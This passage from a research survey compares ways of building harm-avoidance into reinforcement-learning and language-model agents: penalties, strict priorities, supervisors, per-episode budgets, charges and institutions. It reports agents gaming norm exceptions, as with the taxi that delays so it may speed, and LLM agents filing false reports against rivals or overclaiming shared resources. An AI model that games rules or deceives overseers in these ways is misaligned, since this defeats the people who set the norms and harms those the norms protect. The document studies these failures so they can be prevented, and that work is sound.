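Suppose that in the bush example d is 0.1, η is 1, λ starts at 0, and A switches to its best policy as soon as λ changes. A starves B at first, so λ rises by 0.9 at each update. After three updates it reaches 2.7, and A starts taking 4. λ then falls by 0.1 at each update until it drops below 2. A then empties the bush once, and λ goes back up by 0.9. In the long run A starves B one time in ten, which is the cap.

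If a berry is worth 10, the same cycle settles around a λ of 20 without the designer's help. However, A starves B for the first 23 updates instead of the first 3, and if the maximum for λ is below 20, A never stops starving B. The cap on harm also permits some harm unless someone sets it to zero.

### Ranking norms above the task

With a strict priority, harm and reward don't need a common scale. The agent learns to estimate the expected task reward and the expected number of violations for each action. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one among them with the highest expected reward. This is called lexicographic selection, because words in a dictionary are sorted by their first letter, then by their second.

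Alcaraz gives the example of a self-driving taxi in a 50 km/h zone. A customer is standing by the road, and there is a parking spot nearby, so the taxi may not stop in the road.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi discards the first and last actions and drives at 50. At the bush, A rules out taking 6 berries and then takes 4, regardless of how much a berry is worth. Weld and Etzioni's planner also ranked its dont-disturb constraints above the user's orders, but it needed a description of what each action would do. The taxi learns from experience which actions lead to violations, including violations several steps later.

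When avoiding harm has strict priority over other goals, the size of the penalty does not matter. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, proves that the policies with the least expected punishment are the same whether the penalty for each violation is 1 or 1,000, because changing the penalty multiplies every policy's expected punishment by the same factor.

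### Supervisors that reason about norms

All of these methods need a violation detector, which is hard to write when norms have exceptions. For example, a driver may not proceed at a red light, but in some places may turn right if it is safe. Neufeld handled such rules with a normative supervisor, a program that translates the norms and the current situation into logical formulas and uses a theorem prover to determine whether an action is forbidden. In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues used the supervisor to block forbidden actions while the agent was running. In 2022, Neufeld also used it to penalize those actions during training.

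The test was a small version of the video game Pac-Man, on a 5 by 3 grid with one ghost. Pac-Man could earn 200 points by eating the ghost when it turned blue. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent, defined eating a person as not benevolent, and defined eating a blue ghost as eating a person. The prover derived a ban on eating blue ghosts from these norms, though nobody had written that ban down directly. The table shows averages over 1,000 test games played after 9,000 training games.

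| Training | Supervisor blocks forbidden actions in test games? | Games won | Score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| With punishments | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| With punishments | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Blocking alone protected the ghost but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned a strategy it could no longer carry out. Neufeld compares this to a car that detects a ban on crossing private land only when it gets there and has to turn back. A car trained under the ban would have taken another route from the start. Punishment alone left some violations, and combining it with blocking worked best. These results come from one tiny game, but they give designers a good reason to apply a prohibition during training as well as afterwards.

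Later supervisors can weigh competing reasons. Alcaraz gives each stakeholder a model that supplies arguments about whether a norm applies. The taxi company's model contains the argument that taxis may stop in the road, and the law enforcement model contains the counterargument that there is parking nearby, so the ban on stopping still applies. In one 10 by 10 taxi world, the agent learned to avoid violations and still earned 77 of a possible 79 points.

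Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, separates the duty not to harm from the duty to help. In the paper's example, a delivery robot crosses a narrow bridge where it might push people into the river, and where others may already have fallen in. A filter on the robot's actions can enforce the ban on pushing, but it can't produce a rescue, which takes a series of well-chosen actions, so Dargasz trains a separate component for that. The two duties conflict when the robot can reach a drowning person only by pushing someone else off the bridge. The robot learns which duty takes priority from the feedback of a "moral judge", which stands for people such as the system's stakeholders.

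Supervisors have trouble with rules about what to do after breaking another rule. Suppose A ought to leave 4 berries and, if it doesn't, ought to leave at least 2. Neufeld acknowledges that the 2022 method can assign identical punishments in such cases. A would then get the same punishment for leaving 2 berries as for leaving none, so if it is going to break the first rule, it has no reason to leave the 2 berries that keep B alive.

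### MoralityGym and its order of norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 small environments based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In one, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing, three if it pulls a lever, and one if it pushes a bystander onto the track.

Rosen and colleagues turn a designer's strict ranking of norms, such as "avoid personally harming a human" above "minimise deaths", into weights. The lowest norm gets a weight of 1. To get each higher weight, they add 1 to the sum of all the weights below it, then divide by the smallest difference in compliance that the designer considers significant. If that difference is 0.01, three norms have weights of 20,200, 200 and 1. Improving compliance with the top norm by one percentage point then counts for more than perfect compliance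 with everything below it.

The task reward gives an agent 100 for reaching a goal, −1 for each step, and −100 if a trolley hits it. Harm to anyone else does not change the task reward but adds to a separate cost based on the ordered norms. Agents trained only on the task reward therefore tended to protect themselves and did badly at protecting humans.

The researchers compared that training with three methods that used the cost. The first, reward shaping, subtracted the cost times a fixed weight from the task reward. The other two, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, were designed to keep the expected cost below a threshold. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means full compliance with the ordered norms.

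| Scenario | Reward shaping | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Task reward only | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert a trolley from five people to one | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.297 |
| A complex version with several levers | 0.786 | 0.470 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| Push, pull a lever or do nothing | 0.931 | 0.704 | 0.347 | 0.413 | 0.467 |
| The same choice, with self-sacrifice possible | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.625 | 0.192 | 0.955 |

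Reward shaping scored highest in every scenario tested, which weakens the case against penalizing harm instead of forbidding it. The penalty was unusual, though, because it already reflected the order of the norms. Thresholds are also a poor fit for dilemmas in which every option harms somebody, since the agent may be unable to keep harm below a low threshold. Random actions came second in the last row, which is a reason to be cautious about the scores themselves.

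The cost also has a loophole. When an agent breaks a norm against an event, such as pushing someone, it incurs a cost only the first time in each episode. A second push adds no cost under that norm, though a separate norm that counts casualties may still apply.

### Why an average can hide the worst episodes

MoralityGym's score is an average over many episodes, and a cap also limits an average. Suppose A and B visit the bush every day, and B can survive one day a week without food but not several. Over ten weeks, one policy for A leaves B hungry on one day each week. Another has the same average but leaves B hungry on five days in each of two weeks and on none in the other eight.

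Both policies cause ten hungry days, an average of one a week. Both earn A 300 berries, because it takes 6 on the ten greedy days and 4 on the other sixty. A penalty subtracts the same total from each, and a cap of one hungry day a week on average allows both. But B survives under the first policy and dies under the second. The policies differ in the worst tenth of the weeks, here a single week, which has one hungry day under the first policy and five under the second.

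Applying a rule to each week separately can also distinguish the two policies. Suppose A's berries count only in weeks with at most one hungry day. The first policy still scores 300, but the second loses the 38 berries from each of its two bad weeks and scores 224.

If G is an episode's totals of reward and violations and u is the rule that scores them, a designer can maximise either u(E[G]), the score of the average episode, or E[u(G)], the average of the episodes' scores. The two are always equal when u is a weighted sum, so no penalty weight can express "at most one violation per episode".

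### The Craftax experiment

Singh and colleagues tested this idea in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and makes progressively better tools. Only one agent learns, and it lives among game creatures that don't. The researchers defined three dilemmas:

- In No Killing, cows, bats and snails are easy food, and killing one is a violation. The agent can grow plants to eat instead.
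- In Sustainability, each unit of wood beyond the first 8 in an episode is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, killing a hostile creature from more than 5 tiles away is a violation, and a closer kill counts as self-defence.

They trained agents in four ways. The first subtracted 10 points per violation, and in some versions also ended the episode after the first or the fourth violation. The second multiplied the 10-point penalty by weights from 0.1 to 10. The third capped the average number of violations per episode, at 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. The fourth scored each episode by its own totals:

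score = g × task reward − c × violations

The factor g is close to 1 while the episode is within its budget of violations and close to 0 once it goes over. The penalty c is 1 per violation when the budget is above zero and 10 when it is zero.

During training, the agent's reward at each step is the change in its score. Suppose the budget is one kill and the agent has earned 20 points and killed one creature, so its score is about 19. A second kill drops the score to about −2. The reward for that step is about −21, and further task reward in the episode adds almost nothing to the score. Alcaraz warns of two problems with only multiplying the reward by zero after a violation. A second violation makes nothing worse, and an agent with a negative total would gain from a violation because its total would rise to zero. Subtracting a separate penalty for each kill deals with the first problem. The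 second hardly arises in Craftax, where trained agents earned around 30 points or more.

Singh and colleagues did 183 training runs of a billion steps each, three for each setting. They then tested all the agents in an environment that counted every violation but didn't penalize violations or end episodes because of them. In No Killing, an agent trained without an ethical penalty earned 37.1 points and killed at least one creature in 95% of episodes. The next table compares agents with similar mean task reward, each tested over roughly 2,400 episodes.

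| Agent in No Killing | Mean task reward | Episodes with a kill | Episodes with more than one | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty (weight 0.1) | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Cap on the average (0.5) | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The difference between the last two rows is real but small. The agent with a budget killed more than one creature in roughly 10 of about 2,400 episodes, and the agent with a cap did so in roughly 31.

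The weighted penalty looks much worse, but that comparison is harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues call it generous to the weighted agent because that agent earned slightly more. But the agent also committed nearly twice as many violations per step as the agent with a budget, so one would expect its worst episodes to be worse. A weight of 0.1 reduces the 10-point penalty to 1 point, which was too low because the researchers estimate that a kill was worth about 2.5.

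The agent with a budget could also see its running totals, which might have given it an advantage. When the researchers gave these totals to agents with a weighted penalty, the worst tenth of episodes hardly improved, averaging 1.12 kills against 1.18 for a comparable agent without the totals. This suggests that the scoring rule made the difference.

In Sustainability the gap was wider. At a mean task reward of about 34.5, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations with a per-episode budget and 3.73 with a cap on the average. However, one training run collapsed. The agents with a budget also had little reason to use it, because an extra unit of wood was worth barely more than the 1-point penalty. Proportional Force tested almost nothing, because even the unconstrained agent hardly ever attacked from a distance.

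The third dilemma, Proportional Force, exposed a problem with learning the rule from examples. Singh and colleagues trained a small network to imitate their written rule by comparing pairs of episodes. No example episode from this dilemma had more than one violation, and for agents with a high task reward, the network scored episodes with three violations higher than episodes with one.

A per-episode budget also allows harm up to its limit. The agent with a budget of one killed a creature in more than half of its episodes, so a designer who wants no killing has to set the budget to zero.

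### When a large enough penalty is a prohibition

The case for a separate method is much weaker when no harm is tolerated. In No Killing, the plain 10-point penalty, four times the value of a kill, worked nearly as well as a per-episode budget of zero. The penalty, with no early end to episodes, cut the share of episodes with a kill to about 1%, and the agent earned 31.8 points. The zero budget cut the share to roughly 0%, and the agent earned 30.9.

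Neufeld reports a result from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2021) that in finite games, if the agent can comply at all, some finite penalty weight makes it choose the best compliant policy. For each policy that violates more than necessary, divide its extra task reward by its extra expected violations. A finite game has a finite number of fixed policies, so one of these ratios is the highest, and any penalty above it deters them all. In the bush example, the highest ratio is 2, or 20 if a berry is worth 10. In Neufeld's Pac-Man experiment, a weighted penalty and a strict priority produced exactly the same results.

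Defenders of prohibition can accept the theorem and point out that someone has to know the highest ratio. An existing algorithm finds the smallest sufficient weight, but only for the rewards it is given. If the price of berries later rises tenfold, the old penalty fails without warning, while the prohibition still works. This argument is good when rewards may change after the designer has gone, but it has little force in a fixed simulation where the designer can compute the most that A could gain.

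### Small risks that A can't avoid

Strict priority also has a drawback when harm is uncertain. Suppose picking any berries carries a one-in-a-million chance of snapping the branch and starving B, while staying at home carries none. An agent that ranks avoiding B's starvation above everything else stays at home forever, even if a berry is worth 1,000 points. With an ordinary penalty of 3, the same risk lowers A's expected score by 0.000003 points, so A picks its 4 berries.

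A penalty large enough to act as a prohibition would also keep A at home. If a berry is worth 1 point, A gains 4 points by taking a one-in-a-million risk, so the penalty would have to exceed 4 million points to deter A. The weakness of a penalty is that reward can outweigh it, but this also lets an agent accept negligible risks.

Alcaraz acknowledges that strict priority may be too strict, and offers a version with a tolerance margin. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and expected rewards of 10, 15 and 20. Under strict priority, the agent picks the first. With a margin of 0.3, it treats the first two as equally compliant and picks the second because its reward is higher. The margin also helps when learning is incomplete, because under strict priority a tiny error in the estimated violations can rule out an action that is just as safe as the one chosen.

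But someone has to choose the margin, and an agent may use it repeatedly. If A can accept an extra one-in-a-thousand risk of starving B on every visit, it may cause one starvation in a thousand visits without exceeding the margin. A limit on the total risk over a longer period would prevent this, but A would have to track the risks it had already taken.

### Norm avoidance

An agent that is forbidden to violate a norm, whatever the reward, may still gain by making the norm stop applying. Suppose A must leave 2 berries for B unless A would otherwise starve. A could throw away its food on the way, arrive starving and take all 6. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they would be allowed outside.

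Alcaraz saw this happen in one of the taxi worlds. The rules let the taxi exceed the speed limit when it was running late, which they defined as carrying a passenger in the evening. In a version with no penalty for delay before the pickup, the trained taxi waited until evening to collect its passenger and then drove fast. It committed no violation, so counting violations would not have revealed the problem.

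Alcaraz's remedy is to have the agent track who caused an exception. The agent counts as responsible if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. In the next table, a "self-excused breach" is conduct that the norm would have forbidden if the agent had not caused the exception. Each method ranks its aims in strict order.

| Method | Aims, in order | Correct cases |
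|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Most task reward | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | Fewest violations, fewest self-excused breaches, most task reward | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | Fewest violations, fewest self-excused breaches, most goals reached, fewest breaches of any kind, most task reward | 5 of 6 |
| Lex-O | The same as Lex-C, but it forgives some self-excused breaches | 6 of 6 |

In one case, a tram may speed only when it is behind schedule. An agent that maximises reward waits at the stop for extra passengers and then speeds to catch up. All three remedies make it leave on time. In another case, a car may use the pavement because an obstacle blocks the road, but it could take a longer detour instead. Lex uses the pavement because the car didn't put the obstacle there, while Lex-C and Lex-O take the detour.

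Lex-O differs from Lex-C in a case about an electricity grid. A household system may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than its best amount of shared energy. It becomes entitled to buy by giving some of its share to neighbours, which is a goal in its own right. Under Lex-C, the agent gives the energy away but doesn't buy, while under Lex-O it does both, because the exception that permits buying arose while it was pursuing another legitimate goal. Alcaraz thinks Lex-O's behaviour is right but accepts that some people will disagree, and for them Lex-C is correct in all six cases.

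These tests are very small, with only a handful of states in each case and no randomness. Alcaraz wrote both the definition of norm avoidance and the cases, which show that the rankings do what he designed them to do. Lex-C and Lex-O also need someone to label the agent's legitimate goals in advance, and a labelling mistake could excuse the behaviour they are supposed to prevent.

Alcaraz also leaves open what happens when agents create exceptions for each other. Suppose A may empty the bush only when A is starving, and the same rule applies to a third forager, C, at another bush. If C takes A's food store and A takes C's, both arrive at their bushes starving and may eat everything. Neither agent caused its own exception, so both would pass a test of individual responsibility.

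## Letting other agents or an institution set the penalty

If A and C steal each other's food stores, each knows what it has lost, even when no rule covers the theft. Some researchers would therefore let the penalty be set by the agents who bear the loss, or by an institution inside the environment that can react to what happens there. The designer then writes a procedure for setting penalties and doesn't have to list every harm and its penalty in advance.

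### Charging agents for what others lose

Economists have long proposed making people pay for the costs they impose on others, for instance through a tax on pollution. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) adapts this idea to learning agents. At the bush, A would pay a charge equal to the value B loses when A picks berries. Suppose B values its first two berries at 3 each, because it needs them to survive, and any further berries at 0.5 each.

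| Berries A takes | Value to B of what is left | Charge to A | A's berries minus the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 8 | −2 |

A takes 4, although nobody wrote a rule about starvation. If a drought leaves B needing 4 berries, B values each of the first four at 3. The charges become 0, 1, 7 and 13, and A takes only 2. A designer who had penalised A for leaving B fewer than 2 berries would have to notice the drought and rewrite the rule.

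In the full version, every agent reports how much it values each possible joint action. A program chooses the joint action a* with the highest total value and charges agent i

maxₐ Σ vⱼ(a) − Σ vⱼ(a*)

where both sums cover every agent except i. The first term is the most the others could have had if i's wishes had not counted, and the second is what they actually get. Economists call this the VCG mechanism, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. It goes further than a penalty, because A no longer decides for itself how many berries to take.

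The formula also discourages lying. If only A paid, and paid whatever loss B claimed, B could claim that its later berries were worth 5 each, and A would leave it the whole bush. Under the full formula, B also pays for the berries A goes without because of B's claims. If B is honest, A takes 4 berries and goes without 2, so B pays 2 and is left with 6 − 2 = 4. If B exaggerates, it gets all 6 berries, which are really worth 8 to it, but it pays 6 and ends up with 2.

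B has to pay for the food that keeps it alive, which is odd. Ng and colleagues describe the same problem with a seller who must pay to keep goods he already owns. Under one of their remedies, nobody pays unless a sale takes place, but the program must then subsidise the sales. The formula's baseline is a world in which the other agent's wishes don't count, and anyone who thinks the bush belongs to B will reject that baseline. The charges also go to the program, so B gets no compensation.

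Honesty is an agent's best policy for a single decision, whatever the others report, but for a series of decisions Ng and colleagues prove only that it is best if everyone else is honest too. They also assume that all the agents fully understand the environment and the payment rule. In their example, two agents want a treasure worth 100 to the first and 90 to the second. If the first agent subtracts the 90 it expects to pay and reports a value of 10, while the second reports 90, the treasure goes to the second agent even though the first values it more. Ng and colleagues also warn that agents that are still learning what they value may be harder to keep honest.

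An agent that faces a charge can also still harm others whenever it gains more than it is charged. Once a berry is worth more than 3 to A, the highest total comes from giving A the whole bush, and B starves. Ng and colleagues argue that charges could stop a machine that tries to turn everything into paperclips, because the losses to other agents would eventually exceed its gains. They accept that this would fail if one very powerful agent's welfare dominated everyone else's. Defenders can reasonably answer that B should value its life at far more than 6 points, but someone would again have to compare B's points with A's.

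### Learning what the group punishes

People often restrain each other without central control, by honking at bad drivers or leaving one-star reviews. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn from this kind of disapproval. Every agent could see all the punishments in its group, along with what the punisher had seen. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent got a bonus for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicted the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else.

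In one of their two games, agents ate and replanted berries of three colours. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so the group did best by planting a single colour. Half the agents preferred red and half green. Agents could zap each other with a beam that froze the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards removed the target for another 25 steps and took away 10 of its points. Each agent's own colour showed what it had last planted, and an agent that had just eaten might turn grey, so free riders were easy to spot.

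Over 20 training runs, groups with the classifier gave more than half of the field to one colour on average. They also earned more than groups without it, even after losing points to zaps. They zapped each other about as often as before, so the improvement came from choosing different targets. In the second game, about cleaning up pollution, agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than ordinary agents but worse than agents with the public record.

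These agents were learning to share work and agree on a plan, which is a different goal from "do no harm". At the bush, the same process could teach foragers to punish anyone who leaves B fewer than 2 berries, or anyone who leaves B any berries at all, because the classifier copies whatever the group happens to punish early in training. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms, and that enforcing any norm takes effort that may not be worthwhile.

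The best reply is that a pointless norm can still be better than none. A field of blue berries grows faster than one of mixed colours, so even agents that would rather eat red can benefit. This reply doesn't work for a norm that singles out one agent for punishment, since that agent gains nothing from the others' agreement. A designer could rule out the worst norms by forbidding some kinds of punishment, but would have to list those kinds in advance.

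### Who pays for the punishing

Punishing another agent usually leaves the punisher worse off too. If B spends energy chasing A away from the bush, C benefits without helping, so each forager would rather leave the job to somebody else. Vinitsky and colleagues get around this with the bonus for punishing. But *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that two agents of this type maximised the bonus by punishing every action in a coin-collecting game, and neither learned to collect coins.

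Tang and colleagues make punishment reduce the punisher's own reward as well as the target's, and they try to avoid waste. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt its own reward most. The network gives every action a probability, and an action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than one divided by the number of actions. The worst action gets the full punishment, and milder defections get proportionally less. A punishment of intensity w reduces the punisher's reward by wc and the target's by wδ, where c and δ are fixed amounts.

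The agent punishes only some defections. It compares successive periods and lowers its probability of punishing by the share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce defections. If punishment failed in three periods out of four, the probability is 0.25.

A simple game shows how large the fine must be. Five agents each have 1 point, which they can keep or put into a pool. The game triples the pool and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point and loses 0.4. If each of the other four agents fines a non-contributor δ, contributing is worthwhile when 4δ exceeds 0.4, so δ must exceed 0.1. In training, agents cooperated fully when δ was 0.3 or more, even if punishing cost up to 1.4. At 0.2, they did so only when punishing cost 0.4 or less.

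Tang and colleagues also tested a foraging game that models harm more closely. Twelve agents collected berries worth 3 points, but some could take forbidden berries worth 4, and doing so permanently reduced the value of the common berries to 1. The group earned about 439 points with adaptive punishment, not counting points lost to fines or to imposing them, but only about 61 when an untrained network was used to identify defection. Agents that punished every defection also earned about 439, so adapting the probability of punishment made little difference when everyone was learning, though it did reduce wasted punishment of opponents that followed a fixed policy.

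These results show that proportionate fines can train restraint in small games, but not that selfish agents would choose to give up reward to punish others. A formula determines when an agent punishes, and the agent learns only its other actions. Tang and colleagues also chose fines large enough to offset the gain from defecting, so someone still had to work out that gain. The adaptive rule also has a weakness, because if A keeps emptying the bush despite B's fines, the rule treats the fines as ineffective and B punishes A less often.

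The method also defines a defection by the punisher's loss, so fair competition can count as one. The training objective rewards the network for predicting harmful actions and, with a weight β, for spreading its probabilities evenly. In the bush example, if B's reward is the number of berries it eats, the best prediction with β = 2 counts only A's taking 6 berries as a defection, while with β = 4 it also counts taking 4, even though B survives. The disappointed candidates in Mill's exam example would presumably punish the winner for a similar reason.

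### A regulator instead of retaliation

In some settings, peer punishment would itself be harmful. In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman give the example of burglary, where a victim who fights back may endanger both people. Their alternative is a regulator, a separate learning agent that can change the rules but takes no resources itself.

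In one simulation, five players took turns drawing up to 1,500 units from a shared stock. After a set number of turns, a regulator could change the consumption limit and the fine for exceeding it. The regulator observed how much stock was left and how well regrowth had kept up with consumption, and its reward was the players' total reward for the period. The stock regrew fastest at 25,000 units, when it replaced 3,750 units per round, or 750 for each player.

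Cheang and colleagues ran each setting ten times. When the regulator acted every 50 turns, average consumption reached about 600,000 units per episode, compared with the roughly 750,000 that the growth formula could sustain over 1,000 turns. It later fell by about a third, which the researchers think may reflect unstable training. Consumption never reached the same level when the regulator acted only every 500 turns. Larger fines tended to produce higher long-term consumption than smaller ones, but letting the regulator adjust the fine was not noticeably better than keeping it fixed.

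This approach spares victims the burden of punishing, and the regulator can respond to a shortage that nobody predicted. But the designer still has to write the regulator's reward. At the bush, A and B eat 6 berries between them whatever A does, so a regulator that maximises total consumption gains nothing by preventing B's starvation. If its reward includes B's survival, it can learn to set a limit of 4 berries, but the designer has then had to list starvation as a harm again.

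### When agents report each other

A regulator in a simulator can read every agent's consumption directly, but in larger systems it may have to rely on reports, and agents can lie in them. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested reporting among language models in three simulated settings: marketing products on social media, competing to answer chatbot users, and fishing in a shared lake. The norms came from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards. Agents could report each other, and an agent earned nothing after the system removed it.

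Half of the agents in each group were good and half were bad, and all were versions of Qwen3-NEXT-80B-A3B. In the main version, Ye and Steinhardt made the bad agents by training the model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. The good agents had extra training on sound advice and secure code. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and they ran every setting with eight random seeds.

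The simplest system removed anyone who was reported. On social media and in the chatbot market, the bad agents filed many false reports against competitors, though nobody had trained them to, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably out of self-interest, since overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

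Ye and Steinhardt tried four improvements, including "Checked", in which a small language model examines each report before anyone is removed. "Backfire" also removes the author of a rejected report. "RepVote" gives each agent a reputation of (2 + v) / (3 + v + f), where v is its number of valid reports and f its number of false ones. An agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. One false report lowers its reputation to 1/2, and it then needs another agent's support to trigger a check.

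An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing true and false reports. "EscRepVote" therefore makes each false report count more than the one before. With a multiplier of 3, one false report lowers a new agent's reputation to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6.

The table shows how well each system separated violators from compliant agents in the main version. Random removal would score 1, and higher is better.

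| System | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Backfire did worse than chance among the chatbots because it punished honest mistakes as severely as deliberate lies. But it sometimes did best when prompts made the bad agents compete aggressively or misuse reports. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, so a designer who doesn't know which type to expect has good reason to prefer it.

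These scores measure which agents the system removed. They don't show whether the remaining agents learned to behave better, which is the purpose of a training penalty. The labels are also uncertain, because another language model decided which agents had actually violated a norm. That model agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against trusting unchecked reports, because agents made false reports without being told to lie.

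### Caps and congestion prices

An institution can also limit the total amount of harm and let agents decide who causes it. Ng and colleagues give an example of two oil refineries, one of which pollutes twice as much as the other at the same output. If pollution is free, the refineries emit about 303,000 tons of greenhouse gas a day. A price of $190 a ton reduces this to under 29,000 tons, but the authority setting the price has to know what a ton of pollution costs society.

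With a cap, the authority instead auctions 15,000 one-ton permits a day in batches of 3,000, and the winner of each batch pays the other refinery's bid. The cleaner refinery bids $8.4 million for the first batch and the dirtier one bids $6.1 million, so the cleaner one wins and pays $6.1 million. A second batch is worth only $1.6 million to the cleaner refinery, so the dirtier one wins it. The refineries' bids set the price, but someone has to choose the cap of 15,000 tons. At the bush, a cap of 4 berries would protect B even if a berry became worth 10 to A, whereas a charge based on B's losses in the table would not.

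*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested caps on language models. Four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and each submitted one request after seeing what all four needed. If the requests totalled more than 100 units, the program gave each agent a share in proportion to its request. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2, instructed to maximise either their own payoff or total welfare.

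The program capped requests at 30 in two conditions, but the agents could see the cap in only one. Among selfish agents that needed less than 30, 0 of 256 requests were for exactly 30 when the cap was hidden, compared with 7 of 256 when it was visible. Among agents pursuing total welfare, the count rose from 2 to 16. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed brought both counts to zero. The effect is small, but it suggests that a visible limit can become a target. For example, a forager that needs only 2 berries might take 4 because the rule allows it.

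Congestion pricing, which makes use more expensive when demand is high, also looked promising. The next table shows results for GPT-4.1 Mini when pursuing total welfare. An efficiency of 1 is the best possible, and overclaiming means asking for more than the task needs.

| Institution | Efficiency | Overclaiming |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.825 | 0.639 |
| Hidden cap | 0.958 | 0.022 |
| Visible cap | 0.903 | 0.071 |
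| Visible cap and an instruction to request only what is needed | 0.930 | 0 |
| Congestion price | 0.968 | 0.036 |

Abdullah X found these differences after the main analysis and treats them as descriptive. They cover one model in a single-round game, so no agent could learn from the price. With no cap, the same model reached an efficiency of 0.997 when it pursued only its own payoff. Some agents pursuing total welfare had asked for enough to cover everyone's needs, and the combined requests were far too high. Giving agents a concern for others therefore doesn't remove the need for rules about sharing.

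### Victims who can't punish or complain

Those who are harmed may be unable to penalize the agent responsible. An agent that has starved can't fine anyone, and a forager who arrives next year can't object when a branch is broken today. In Tang and colleagues' method, an agent can punish only those it can observe, so B has no recourse if A has left by the time B finds the bush empty. In the social media experiment, the norms against deceptive advertising protect users, but only competing marketing agents could file reports. The simulated users could only vote for the posts they liked.

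Other agents can punish on the victim's behalf. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents punish according to the group's norms even when they have lost nothing themselves, so C could punish A for starving B. This works only if the group has learned to disapprove of what A did. An institution is more dependable if it can measure B's loss directly, but it must also decide how to divide the penalty when A and C strip the bush together.

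Ng and colleagues note that designers can also treat a shared resource as an agent that takes no actions and whose reward depends on how much the others consume. A loss could then be reported for the berry bush whenever A broke a branch, and A would be penalized. The bush has no preferences, though, so someone would have to write its reward function and decide how much a branch is worth.

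## Which losses count as harm, and who pays when several agents cause one

A regulator that fines foragers for what others lose needs a rule for which losses count. If every loss counts, A is fined for outrunning B to a bush, for accepting a berry from B, and for shoving B away from A's own food. Most people would excuse A in at least some of these cases. The five ways of writing harm into a reward treat these cases differently, and not always as their designers would have wanted.

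### Fair competition

Suppose a second bush has 2 berries, B has already eaten enough, and A wins a race for the berries. B won't starve, so A can race freely under either a penalty for starving B or a ban on it. A broader ban on leaving B worse off would keep A out of every race it might win.

If A's reward includes B's welfare multiplied by a coefficient, B's 2 berries count in full, and A lets B win once the coefficient exceeds 1. When one side gains exactly what the other loses, as in ordinary Pong, a coefficient of 1 leaves no reason to compete.

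A counterfactual penalty depends on its baseline. If the baseline is a world without A, B has lost 2 berries. If it is the result of a fair race, B has lost nothing unless A won by tripping B. The fair-race baseline fits Mill's exam example best because it penalizes cheating but not winning fairly, though someone has to work out who would have won without the trip.

Ng and colleagues' charging scheme would make A pay what the 2 berries were worth to B, much as an auction does. The charge is a price for food and doesn't mean that A did anything wrong. Foragers that punish anyone who lowers their reward would also fine A.

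### Losses that the other agent accepted

Mill also exempted conduct that affects other people only with their free and undeceived consent. Suppose B gives A 2 berries, and in return A watches for predators. A detector for "took berries from B" flags this trade unless it can recognise an agreement. A reward that includes B's welfare handles the trade well, because it counts both the protection B gets and the berries B gives up. It handles a gift less well, because B gets nothing back that the reward can measure.

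The designer of a counterfactual penalty can make keeping the agreement the default action, so that A harms B if it takes the berries and falls asleep on watch. A prohibition needs a waiver, which gives A a reason to pressure B into granting one. For example, A could threaten to strip the bush unless B agrees to hand over 2 berries. Agreeing leaves B better off than if A carried out the threat, but worse off than if A had never made it, so the designer needs a baseline for judging the threat before B's consent can count.

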